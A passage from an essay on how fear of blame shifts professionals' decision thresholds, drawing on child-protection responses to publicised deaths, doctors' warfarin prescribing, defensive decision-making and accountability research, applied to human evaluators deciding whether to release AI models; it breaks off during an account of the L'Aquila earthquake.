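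The other difficulty, which a larger sample doesn't remove, is that guardians are social workers too. They had read the same newspapers, and when Cafcass asked them in 2012 why applications had risen, 58 of the 121 who answered mentioned Peter's case. If the whole profession became more cautious in November 2008, an application that would have seemed hasty a year earlier may have seemed about right. Cafcass couldn't check this because it had no ratings of applications from before the publicity. The third survey suggests that guardians' standards can shift. Family Law's *Research shows social workers are taking the right actions to keep children* (2014) reports that guardians judged 39% of applications from November 2013 to be late, and that Cafcass offered, as one explanation, that they had become less tolerant of delay.

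In Cafcass's 2012 study, the guardians thought the council should have tried something else first in 14.6% of cases, up from 10.3% in the first survey. The alternative was most often a firmer child protection plan or a parenting course. So perhaps one application in seven was avoidable, though the guardians rarely called an application premature.

Court decisions give only limited evidence about whether councils were bringing weak cases. Judges did not have to worry about criticism from The Sun, so they would presumably have turned down more applications if councils had been filling the courts with weak ones. Of the 37 councils that answered the survey by Macleod and colleagues, 25 reported no change in the proportion of applications that the courts approved, and three reported a rise. This is mildly reassuring, but 115 councils did not answer. The directors' association, ADCS (2024), describes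 a larger survey from April 2010 in which every kind of child protection work had increased except the granting of full care orders. This may be because applications were weak or only because the courts were slow. Even in November 2011 the average care case took 56 weeks, so many of the applications from the winter of 2008–09 would still have been waiting for a decision at the time of the survey.

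Macleod and colleagues interviewed 29 people in six councils, and several of them talked about "defensive practice", but always in some other team, council or agency. They said it was business as usual in their own offices. One senior manager suggested that some other councils now found it easier to approve taking a child into care, because the people who controlled the money saw a missed case as a threat to their own reputations. People who have just watched colleagues lose their jobs are unlikely to tell a researcher that they are removing children to protect themselves, and they may not realise they are doing it.

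Even justified care applications did some harm because so many arrived at once. The National Audit Office's *Cafcass's response to increased demand for its services* reports that Cafcass had to handle about 200 extra care cases a month. Between November 2008 and July 2009, the number of children in care proceedings without a dedicated court adviser rose from about 250 to 1,250. Cafcass eventually reduced the backlog with extra money, but for some months children whose cases had nothing to do with the panic were more likely to wait.

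### Sixty American tragedies

England had one scandal, and the news reached every council on the same day, so researchers can't compare councils that heard it with councils that didn't. The United States is more useful for that comparison because states or counties run child protection there, and a death that fills the newspapers in one may go almost unnoticed in the next.

Seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown died in Brooklyn in January 2006. Investigators from the city's child protection agency had visited her family but left her at home. The New York Post put her on its front page for nine days in a row. Within a week the agency had disciplined six workers, suspending three of them without pay. Removals of children from their homes in New York City, which had been falling for five years, rose from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006. More than 50 children known to the agency have died in every year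 since 2011, when the city's published counts begin, without a comparable jump in removals.

Heath (2023), in *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, asked whether New York was typical. She searched the archives of 108 local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 for stories about children who had died of abuse or neglect. Some places have more newspapers than others, so she picked out the months in which a place's coverage was at least three standard deviations above its own average. There were 246 such months. Many came in clusters because a trial or a second death kept the subject in the news, so she counted each cluster once, which left 60 highly publicised events.

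She then followed removals of children under ten for two years before and two years after each event. She compared them with removals in other places (25 on average) that had no such event in the previous three years or the following two. This design, called an event study, assumes that removals in both groups would have moved in parallel without the publicity, as they had before the events. The 55 states and counties in the study contained more than four-fifths of the country's children under ten.

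After a highly publicised death, the rate at which agencies removed children from home for the first time rose by 19% and stayed up for at least 24 months. The increase was about 6 children per 10,000 a year, from a base of 38. In places without such a death, removals changed by that much in fewer than one year in twenty-five. Once an agency had accepted a report of suspected abuse for investigation, the chance that it would remove the child rose by about 10%. The number of reports hardly increased, so the public was not the main cause of the rise in removals.

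Heath found that the reaction to a death depended on its news coverage. An experienced investigator should learn very little from one more death, since about three children die of maltreatment every month in an average state. Yet removals rose by 23% where the story appeared in the first five pages of the paper. The rise was only 6%, which could have been chance, where there were just as many stories but none near the front. Removals also rose by 21% in the months with the heaviest coverage, compared with 7% in months with only slightly unusual coverage, which again could have been chance.

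Newspapers may give more space to deaths that reveal something, such as an agency that ignored repeated warnings, in which case heavy coverage would be a sign of useful information. Heath's partial answer is that no month of heavy coverage coincided with a local team playing in a national final, a local mass shooting or a weather emergency. Events like these can displace coverage of a child's death without making the death less informative.

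I find this persuasive, with two reservations. First, the rise was larger, at 24%, when the dead child was already known to the agency. Staff have the most to fear from those cases, but also the most to learn from them. Second, removals began to rise as much as three months before coverage peaked. Heath suggests that agencies expected the coverage, since the typical child had died two months earlier, but they may also have been reacting to the death itself. The less publicised deaths produced "no detectable response", but there may still have been a small one.

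Heath's figures measure the effect of everything that followed the headlines, which included more than blame. For example, the mayor of New York announced $16 million for extra staff and training in the same month as the suspensions. Money is probably not the whole explanation, because an earlier American study by Juliet Gainsborough, which Heath cites, linked child welfare scandals to new laws but found no change in spending. Nobody has separated the effect of investigators' fear for their jobs from the effect of managers' instructions to take fewer chances.

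After the death in 2004 of Savanna, a three-year-old whose family was under official supervision, Dutch prosecutors charged the social worker responsible for supervising the family. A court acquitted the worker in 2007. The prosecution was a very clear threat to an individual, but every social worker in the Netherlands heard about the death, the coverage and the prosecution. If the number of children removed from their families changed afterwards, we could not tell which of the three had caused it.

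If AI evaluators behave as the American agencies did, an incident that dominates the news will change their next judgments more than an equally informative one that appears only in an internal report. A company could test this by recording its evaluators' risk estimates before and after both kinds of incident.

### Panic or correction?

American critics of child removal call a surge like New York's a "foster care panic". They argue that frightened agencies take children who would have been safe at home, and that each panic undoes years of work to keep families together. Heath's figures support the second claim. Removals normally fell by 1.8% a year, so by her estimate one publicised death reversed about nine years of decline, though that decline may not have been progress.

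To test the first point, she examined which children the agencies were taking. She built a statistical model that used details of each investigation, such as the type of allegation and the family's history, to predict whether a child left at home would be investigated again within six months. She then divided the children into ten equal groups by predicted risk. After a publicised death, removals rose by 30% in the highest-risk group, much less in the next three groups, and not at all in the lowest four, a pattern that would be unlikely if agencies were panicking and removing children indiscriminately.

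Some children also seem to have been safer as a result. Heath looked at hospital records from 15 states and counties. Among children on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, admissions mainly for an injury fell by 7%, and admissions for conditions that doctors associate with abuse or neglect fell by 10%. Admissions did not change among privately insured children, whom agencies seldom investigate. There was about one fewer injury admission for every six extra removals.

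Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a removal does, which Heath does not claim to know. Her rough calculation uses an earlier estimate that put the lifetime cost of maltreatment at about $1.06 million per victim in today's money. If six removals prevent one case and do no other good, they are worthwhile as long as each of the five unnecessary ones does less than about $213,000 worth of harm.

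Other results are less favourable to the agencies. Child deaths, which had caused the outcry, did not fall. Agencies may be unable to prevent most deaths of small children from accident or violence, but Heath's estimates rule out a change of more than about 5% in either direction. Injury admissions among all children did not fall either, though a drop confined to Medicaid patients would lower that total by only a few per cent, so random variation may have hidden it. Courts permanently ended the parents' rights in a smaller share of the new removals than of earlier ones, which suggests that the extra children were, on average, in less danger than those agencies were already removing.

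Removals also rose more among Black children, by 12.7 per 10,000 compared with 4.0 among White children, which widened the gap between their removal rates by 31%. Agencies had already been removing Black children at nearly twice the White rate, so the proportional increases were closer, at about 17% and 15%. But the difference persisted among children with similar predicted risk. In the fifth of the ten risk groups, the increase was close to zero for White children and about ten times as large for Black children. Some of this difference arises because the rates are per child in the population and agencies investigate Black families more often, but that could hardly account for a tenfold difference. The race of the child who died didn't explain it either, since removals of Black children also rose more after the death of a White child. Heath takes this as evidence of error, perhaps from stereotyping,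 but leaves open whether agencies were removing too many Black children or too few White ones.

All these children were under ten, and the evidence for teenagers points the other way. In a 2014 paper, William Warburton and colleagues studied what happened after one highly publicised death in Canada. As Heath summarises it, agencies removed more older children, and as a result fewer of them finished high school and more later claimed welfare. Other research she cites similarly found that foster care tended to help younger children in borderline cases and harm older ones. An agency that lowers its threshold for removing children of all ages after a scandal may therefore help the younger ones and harm the older ones.

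In both countries, publicity seems to have influenced decisions more than the facts of the death did, but the extra interventions mainly involved children about whom there was already good reason to worry, so most of this was not panic. The English guardians thought that many of the applications were overdue, and the American hospital figures suggest that some of the removals prevented injuries. To that extent the blame corrected an existing error, but it did so haphazardly. A child who needed to leave home in the week after the front page had probably needed to leave the week before, and whether anyone came for her depended partly on whether football was competing for news coverage.

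## How does expected blame shift a go/no-go decision?

English councils went to court sooner to take children into care after the Baby P trial, and American agencies removed more children from their homes after a child's death made the front page. Officials in both countries were probably acting on a lower probability of harm than before. An AI evaluator also has a threshold, a probability of harm above which she will say no-go, even if she has never put a number on it. Simple algebra shows where that threshold should be and which way fear of blame will move it.

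### Where the threshold belongs

Imagine one person who both judges a model and decides on its release, and who cares only about the people it will affect. She thinks the model will prove dangerous with probability p. If she releases a dangerous model, the harm is L. If she blocks a safe one, people lose benefits worth D. Releasing the model therefore has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. She should say no when releasing costs more:

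p × L > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D / (D + L)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10, so she should block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the values behind it. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) mentions the journalist Ron Suskind's account of Vice President Dick Cheney, who would not tolerate even a 1% chance of overlooking weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Anyone who sets the threshold at 1% is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be right for nuclear weapons, but it is easier to debate once someone has stated it.

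Now suppose that the decision-maker also worries about herself. She expects a miss to cost her M in blame and a false alarm to cost her F, after allowing for the chance that nobody ever blames her. Her threshold becomes:

(D + F) / (D + F + L + M)

A larger M lowers the threshold, so she blocks more models, and a larger F has the opposite effect. If blame raises M and F by the same percentage, the threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on their ratio. Heath similarly describes American child-welfare investigators as removing a child when they expect leaving the child at home to have worse consequences.

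### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company must judge 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A miss (releasing a dangerous model) causes 9 units of harm and a false alarm (blocking a safe one) causes 1, so the best threshold for blocking a model is a 10% chance that it is dangerous.

The company's test gives each model a score. The scores of safe models and dangerous models each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation (a measure of spread), but the average for dangerous models is 1.5 standard deviations higher. Some safe models still score higher than some dangerous ones, so no cut-off separates the two groups completely.

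Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 9. Dangerous and safe models are equally likely to score halfway between the two groups' averages, so that score leaves the odds at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The evaluator should therefore block every model that scores above the halfway point. She will miss 22.7% of the dangerous models and block the same share of the safe ones.

Suppose she has watched a colleague go through a public scandal, and a miss now feels three times as bad to her as it did before. Her threshold falls to 1/28, or 3.6%. The cut-off drops almost to the average score of a safe model, so she blocks about half of the safe models. If she is instead afraid of the sales department, and a false alarm feels five times as bad as before, her threshold rises to 5/14, or 35.7%, and she releases most of the dangerous models.

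| What the evaluator fears | Threshold | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Expected loss per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | 10% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 40.8 |
| Blame for misses (felt cost × 3) | 3.6% | 6.9% | 49.3% | 50.6 |
| Blame for false alarms (felt cost × 5) | 35.7% | 62.7% | 3.4% | 59.5 |
| Both | 15.6% | 34.1% | 13.8% | 43.1 |

The losses in the last column include only harm to other people, at 9 units for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. For every 100 models the company judges, fear of a scandal cuts the number of dangerous models released from more than two to fewer than one. But it also blocks 24 more safe models, and the total loss rises by about a quarter. An observer who counted only the disasters would think the scandal had helped the company.

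In the last row, the scandal improves the evaluator's judgment. Commercial pressure had made her far too lax, and the fear of misses brings her most of the way back to the best threshold. To cancel the commercial pressure exactly, the fear would have to make her weigh a miss five times as heavily, and anything stronger would make her too cautious. Something similar may have happened with England's overdue care applications, though a scandal would produce exactly the right amount of fear only by luck.

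These fears don't make the test better at distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones. If the company improved the test so that the averages were two standard deviations apart, an evaluator with no fear of blame would make each type of error 15.9% of the time, and the loss would fall to 28.6. An evaluator who feared a scandal would lose 34.8 with the better test, which is still less than an evaluator with no fear of blame loses with the old one. On these numbers, a company would gain more from improving its tests than from reducing its staff's fear of blame. The example leaves out the possibility that a frightened evaluator would work harder and improve the test herself.

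The least certain part of the example is how bad each error is. Nobody knows whether releasing a dangerous AI model is 9 times or 9,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the ratio must be different for a model that helps with fraud and one that helps start a pandemic. If the true ratio were 27, the frightened evaluator's threshold would have been correct.

### When one person judges and another decides

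An evaluator who only advises cannot change an executive's threshold, but she can get the same result by inflating her risk estimate. Suppose she thinks a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. If she weights a miss three times as heavily and lets that affect her report, she will triple the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. An executive with a threshold of 10% will then block a model he would have released on her honest estimate.

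The effects of the two people's fears also multiply. If the executive is just as afraid of a scandal and has already lowered his own threshold to 3.6%, the company will block any model that the evaluator honestly gives more than a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. Neither of them chose that figure, because each added a safety margin without knowing about the other's. A longer chain of nervous reviewers could lower it further, while commercially minded reviewers would raise it.

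### What doctors do after a patient bleeds

Some of the best evidence that one bad outcome can change a professional's later decisions comes from doctors in Ontario. Warfarin slows blood clotting, which prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can also cause severe bleeding. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used health records from 1994 to 2002 to study how doctors reacted when a patient had severe bleeding after being prescribed warfarin, or a stroke after not being prescribed it.

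The researchers found 530 doctors who had a patient on warfarin hospitalized with a severe bleed and who had also treated other patients with atrial fibrillation shortly before and after. For each doctor, they compared the last of these other patients treated in the 90 days before the bleed with the first treated in the 90 days after. Because each comparison involved a single doctor, differences in training or boldness between doctors could not explain the result.

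The share of patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5% before the bleed to 41.9% afterwards. Once Choudhry and colleagues adjusted for the patients' other risks, the odds of a prescription were 21% lower, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. The drop was clearer among patients treated three to six months after the bleed, whose odds were 40% lower, equivalent to a fall from about 48 prescriptions per 100 patients to 36. The odds were still 28% lower nine to twelve months after the bleed.

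The study found no such effect after strokes. Another 704 doctors had a patient with atrial fibrillation who had a stroke while not taking warfarin. They prescribed warfarin to 36.9% of their patients before the stroke and 35.9% after it. In the second half of the year after the stroke, the odds of a prescription were a little over 20% higher than before it, but this could have been chance. The sample was only large enough to reliably detect a rise of 30% or more, so the study may have missed a smaller increase in prescribing.

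As a check, Choudhry and colleagues looked at ACE inhibitors, heart drugs that have little to do with bleeding. Doctors prescribed these as often as before, which suggests that they had not become warier of drugs in general. More than 90% of the patients in the comparison were at high risk of a stroke, so many of those who didn't get warfarin would probably have been better off with it. Doctors already knew that warfarin can cause bleeding, so one more case gave them little reason to change their minds.

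The records contain nothing about blame, and no one may have criticised these doctors. Choudhry and colleagues offer two explanations that don't depend on criticism. A dramatic bleed is easy to remember, which can make bleeding seem more common than it is. Doctors may also feel worse about harm they caused by acting than about harm they failed to prevent. This regret would work like M and F in the formula, as a private penalty that the decision-maker adds to one of the errors. The study therefore shows that a single bad experience can move a threshold for months, but not how much more it would move if newspapers and lawyers were involved.

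People don't always prefer inaction. Social workers removed more children after a death that followed a decision to leave a child at home. Perhaps the doctors and the social workers were both avoiding the error that people could most easily trace to them. A bleed can be traced to the prescription, whereas a stroke can look like a result of the disease. When a child known to the council dies, the death can be traced to whoever closed the case. Releasing an AI model is an action and its harm is traceable, so whether evaluators prefer inaction or avoid traceable errors, an incident should make them more cautious, unless they have more to fear from their commercial colleagues.

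### How often do people decide defensively?

People make a defensive decision when they choose an option that protects them over the one they think is best. Outsiders can seldom identify such a decision, because the same choice could be an honest judgment. Researchers therefore have to ask the people who made it.

In *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half had been defensive. In an earlier survey of American doctors by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering scans the patient did not need.

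Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team treated failure as something to learn from, and more if the team's first response to an error was to look for the culprit. The correlation was moderate (0.31). Artinger and colleagues point out that it does not establish cause, and all the answers came from the same questionnaire, so a manager who disliked her workplace may have given negative answers throughout. Together, the factors they measured, including age, experience and job satisfaction, explained only about 13% of the variation between managers.

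Artinger and colleagues regard 2.5 in 10 as a low estimate because people tend to under-report their own bad behaviour. Bosses also had to forward the invitation to their subordinates, and those with something to hide may not have done so. But the questionnaire's introduction to the subject described such decisions as frequent in organisations, which could have made managers more willing to confess or to count doubtful cases.

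The managers' examples suggest that people protect themselves from more than scandal. About 35% of the examples involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and another 19% giving in to a superior. One manager kept a senior member of staff whom he expected to damage the team, to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from above, although an outsider seemed better. When asked about causes, 11% of managers mentioned fear, mainly in other people, and none of the examples described a manager who was too afraid.

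For a safety team, these small daily pressures may matter as much as the prospect of a public inquiry. An evaluator who wants to avoid an argument with the product team has a reason to approve a doubtful model. Defensive decisions can therefore be reckless as well as timid. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overpriced but bought it because everyone else was buying. If the price collapsed, many others would have made the same mistake. An AI company that releases a model because its rivals have released similar ones has some of the same protection from blame.

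Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Coping with uncertainty* that defensive decisions cost one organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. They described this as a first estimate.

### Whose risk are they avoiding?

Munro prefers to call child protection workers "risk-to-self averse" rather than the usual "risk-averse", because they rarely have a safe option. A child may suffer harm at home or in care, so a worker who avoids blame passes the risk to someone else. If she takes a child away "just in case", the child and the family bear it. If she refers a doubtful case to another agency, colleagues there must investigate it, and many such investigations end with no further action after a frightening few weeks for the parents. She may also trust a computerised risk score too much, because relying on it spares her from making the hard decision herself.

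Whole agencies do this as well. In *Managing societal and institutional risk in child protection*, Munro argued that child protection services had begun to put risks to themselves ahead of the risks they exist to manage, such as harm to children.

An AI evaluator who is unsure about a model can avoid the decision in similar ways. She can ask for another outside test, send the case to the executives without a recommendation, or apply a numerical cut-off in place of her own judgment. Each of these can also be good practice, and fixed cut-offs exist partly to stop people from talking themselves into a release. The choice is defensive when she makes it to protect herself from blame. To check her motive, she can ask whether she would do the same if nobody could ever connect her with the result.

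Blocking a model can also lead customers to use a rival's model that has had less testing. If that model causes harm, the rival will be blamed rather than the company that blocked its own model. Whether blocking the model makes the public safer depends on what people use instead, and an evaluator can't learn that by testing her own company's model.

### Swinging from one error to the other

If blame follows whichever error happened last, an organisation may never settle on a threshold. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics faulted American intelligence agencies for failing to connect the clues before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for connecting too many when analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that has just missed an attack gives warnings on weaker evidence. After enough false alarms, it gets a reputation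 for unreliable warnings, so it demands stronger evidence and eventually misses something again.

Tetlock and Mellers describe this with signal detection theory, the mathematics behind the invented example. The theory separates the position of the threshold (beta) from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart (d prime). Ping-pong changes beta but not d prime, and over time it may even reduce accuracy, because analysts who are busy defending old judgments have less time to find out why those judgments were wrong. Tetlock and Mellers say that their curves are speculative and that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are. Fear of another miss may not fully explain the Iraq error, since official commissions also worried about political pressure on intelligence analysts.

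Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found that the officials were overconfident and especially prone to false positives. People who feared being blamed for a miss would also lean toward false positives, but Friedman found similar biases in the general public, so fear of blame may explain little of the officials' bias.

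Records from New Zealand's child protection service show one half of a swing in more detail. The number of children with formally recorded reports rose from 29,561 in the year to mid-2002 to 53,589 three years later. In *The Underlying Instability in Statutory Child Protection*, Mansell concluded that most of the increase came from changes in how people reported and screened cases, and little of it from a rise in abuse. Between 2000 and 2004, reports were higher in weeks with heavy media coverage, even after he adjusted for the season and the upward trend. Two exceptional spikes, in August 2000 and December 2003, followed the most intense coverage of child deaths.

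In the second period, after Coral Burrows was killed, newspapers accused the service of ignoring a call from her father. An official report identified the call-centre social worker who had not passed the call on. Other reports told staff to record a case formally whenever they were in doubt. Mansell describes this as deliberately leaning towards false alarms.

Some of the change was accidental. The service had installed a fax machine so that people who could not get through by telephone could still report a concern. Staff turned about 95% of faxes into formal cases, compared with 20–25% of telephone calls. Between 2001 and 2005 the number of children reported by fax quadrupled, while the number reported by telephone rose by only a fifth. The faxed cases were less likely to need further action, so the fax machine had apparently lowered the threshold for opening a case. An AI company could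 also lower its threshold by accident if it added an alarm that sends every odd result to a review committee.

Mansell's companion article, *Stabilisation of the Statutory Child Protection Response*, explains why a service might later swing back towards less intervention. A child's death is visible at once, whereas the burden of extra investigations builds up over months or years. By the time managers notice it, they are so short of staff that they want to cut the caseload immediately, and they cut it too far. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a model of the system, and Mansell did not measure a swing back. In his data the pressure ran almost entirely towards more intervention. England's move from the Beckford inquiry to the outcry over Cleveland looks more like a full swing, but two scandals in two places are weak evidence of a pattern.

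An organisation can also make many errors of both kinds at once. Devine and Parker (2022) argue in *The question of balance* that England's child protection system seems to investigate large numbers of harmless families while failing to protect large numbers of abused children. If so, the system is poor at telling the two kinds of family apart, and its threshold may also be misplaced. Moving the threshold after another scandal would then reduce harm to one group only by increasing harm to the other.

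### Could an organisation choose its threshold openly?

Tetlock and Mellers propose that analysts give numerical probabilities, which are then scored against what happened. Elected politicians would decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and defend that choice in public. A politician who wanted to act on a 1% chance could say so, but could not press analysts to call it 20%. Mansell similarly wants the child protection service to estimate how often it makes each kind of error, publish the figures and set its threshold deliberately.

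Munro, in *Response to “Stabilisation of the Statutory Child Protection Response”*, could not imagine a politician "being suicidal enough" to announce an acceptable number of child deaths from abuse, although the British government has an official acceptable number of deaths from radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. She thought it more realistic to teach the public about the harm that needless investigations do to families. Tetlock and Mellers see the same difficulty with terrorism. Few politicians would admit to tolerating any chance of missing a radioactive bomb in an American city, even though tolerating none would mean raising the alarm about everything.

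The capability thresholds that AI companies publish don't specify how likely a disaster must be before the company decides not to proceed. A company that wrote down a figure, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, would give its accusers evidence to use against it after an incident. Without a figure, the evaluator and the executive each have to guess how much risk the other will tolerate, and both may add a margin to protect themselves.

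Scoring is also harder for AI than for intelligence work, because evaluators judge so few models. They could still practise on smaller questions with quick answers, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. A few hundred such forecasts would show whether a team's estimates rose after an incident at another company, and whether test results justified any rise.

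## When does blame make evaluators sound too sure?

Fear of blame can lead an evaluator to block models she would once have approved. It can also make her more confident in conclusions she has already reached, including that a model is safe. The effect depends largely on whether she has committed to a conclusion before she starts thinking about her critics.

### Defending a position already taken

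Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four controversial policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants were promised confidentiality. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and some of them learned beforehand whether that person was liberal or conservative. About half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and the others marked their positions first.

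Coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Another, who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3.

| Who would hear the opinion | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (confidential) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
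| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to justify their views to a stranger whose own views they didn't know thought more about both sides, but only if they had not yet taken a position. If they had, expecting to justify themselves made their thinking simpler. Taking a position made almost no difference to people promised confidentiality, so it was not enough on its own to simplify thinking. People who knew the listener's politics and had not yet taken a position tended to move their opinions towards the listener's.

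Complex thinking can still be inaccurate, and nobody in the experiment stood to lose a job. In other experiments by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their predictions became less overconfident. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens biases, strengthens them or has no effect. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people respect their audience, do not know its views and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

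Safety teams seldom work under those conditions. An evaluator usually knows that the executives who will read her report hope to release the model. After the release, she has a verdict to defend and may soon have to judge the next model in the series. If that model gets similar test results and she calls it dangerous, she implies that she was wrong about the last one. She may also think that her critics in the press don't understand the technology. Beck quotes a review by Tetlock which found that people may assert their views even more vigorously when they think an audience has no right to influence them.

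### Investing more in a mistake

Psychologists call putting more money or effort into a failing plan "escalation of commitment". One explanation is that stopping would mean admitting the mistake. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to prevent it. Their participants made an investment, learned that it was doing badly and then decided how much more to put in.

*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, reports that the experiment covered six procedures. Participants invested less if they had set a minimum target below which they would change course, if the experimenters had made failure less threatening, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision. They invested more if they expected others to judge the success of their first investment. Listing the pros and cons of each option did not seem to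 help.

The results on accountability may not be reliable. Other researchers later repeated that part of the study as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind, even when they tried again with stronger instructions and more participants. Barry Staw's original 1976 experiment on escalation tested whether people put more into a failing choice when they had made it themselves, and attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports a further attempt, which gave partial support. These experiments are weak evidence that fear of blame would make an evaluator defend a bad verdict more stubbornly, though it might well do so.

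Other people may also reward persistence. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people responded better to decision-makers who took sunk costs (money already spent that can't be recovered) into account. Some of that trust may be deserved. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that people who had stuck with a losing plan later returned 15% more money in a test of trustworthiness than people who had backed out. Participants were also as likely to persist in private as in public, so they were not simply performing for an audience.

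Dorison and a colleague, Ariella Kristal, have since studied a possible solution, which the McDonough School of Business describes as a public pledge to change course if a specific event occurs. AI companies make a similar pledge when they set capability thresholds before testing a model. The pledge is weaker if the company can change a threshold after a model reaches it.

### Why advisers sound certain

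Evaluators have to persuade people as well as inform them. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisers tried to sell their judgments to customers. Their overconfidence helped them make sales, and competition made them more overconfident. An outside testing organisation that competes for contracts has a similar reason to sound certain. Serious AI incidents are rare, so its customers may take years to find out that it was too confident.

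But people don't necessarily want false certainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said one outcome was more likely than another. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that in all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to follow a numerical forecast if it came with a confidence interval, a range that should usually contain the true figure.

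So an evaluator who gives a model a 3–8% chance of causing serious harm might be as persuasive as one who calls it safe. But the participants in these studies had no product to launch, and an executive who does may be less willing to hear that the risk could be as high as 8%.

### Being wrong together

An adviser can also protect herself by agreeing with everyone else. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents a mathematical model in which two managers who worry about their reputations decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Some managers are able and some are not, and employers can judge them only by their decisions and the results. The model assumes that able managers tend to receive the same information, because each sees part of the same truth, while the others see only random noise.

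Employers treat agreement between managers as a sign of ability. If two managers both invest and lose money, it looks like bad luck that nobody could have foreseen, but a manager who loses money alone looks incompetent. The second manager may therefore copy the first even when her own information points the other way. Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarises this as "share the blame" in *Reputational Herding*. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the model will copy each other even if able managers do not receive the same information.

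Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, report the worry that intelligence analysts will copy one another if their employers judge them only by results, reasoning that "they can't fire all of us". Reputation may offer some protection. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that experts with a strong reputation will copy others less, because they trust their own information and can survive a mistake. It also predicts that experts will copy more when their information overlaps.

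Many AI evaluators run similar tests, so their information overlaps a good deal. If two outside organisations read the company's conclusion before writing their own, three matching verdicts may contain little more evidence than one. An executive who counts them as three independent opinions will be overconfident, even if each evaluator had private doubts. The company could prevent some of this by collecting each team's estimate before any team sees the others'.

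### Letting the score decide

A test score can also protect an evaluator from blame, because she can say she only followed the result, like social workers who rely on computerised risk scores. Munro accepts that in many fields such tools have predicted better than professionals. But a child protection tool is built from data on reported families, and surveys of adults who were abused as children suggest that poor and ethnic minority families are over-represented in those reports. If officials then update the tool with cases it helped to select, the bias can grow, and a worker who looks only at the score can't see it.

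Munro also cites research on a safety measure in English hospitals. Staff were supposed to use it to find problems, but they largely saw it as "a way of distributing heat", meaning blame, and this was partly why they used it incorrectly.

An AI evaluator faces the same temptation when a model scores just below the cut-off. Most tests measure a stand-in for the real danger, such as answers to questions about laboratory work instead of success in a laboratory. If she has reason to think the stand-in is poor, she ought to say so, but then she becomes responsible for that judgment. Reporting only that the model passed is safer for her and sounds more certain than her own opinion would.

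### L'Aquila

The best-known prosecution of experts for misplaced reassurance followed an earthquake in L'Aquila, a town east of Rome. Small tremors had alarmed residents in early 2009. On 31 March, six experts discussed the danger at a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, an official advisory panel. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, then head of Italy's geophysics institute, thought a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but said nobody could completely rule it out.

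Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, gave the public a more comforting message. He told a television interviewer that the tremors were releasing energy and the situation looked favourable. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake hit the town. It killed 309 people, according to Pocketmags' *Italian court acquits six convicted seismologists*.

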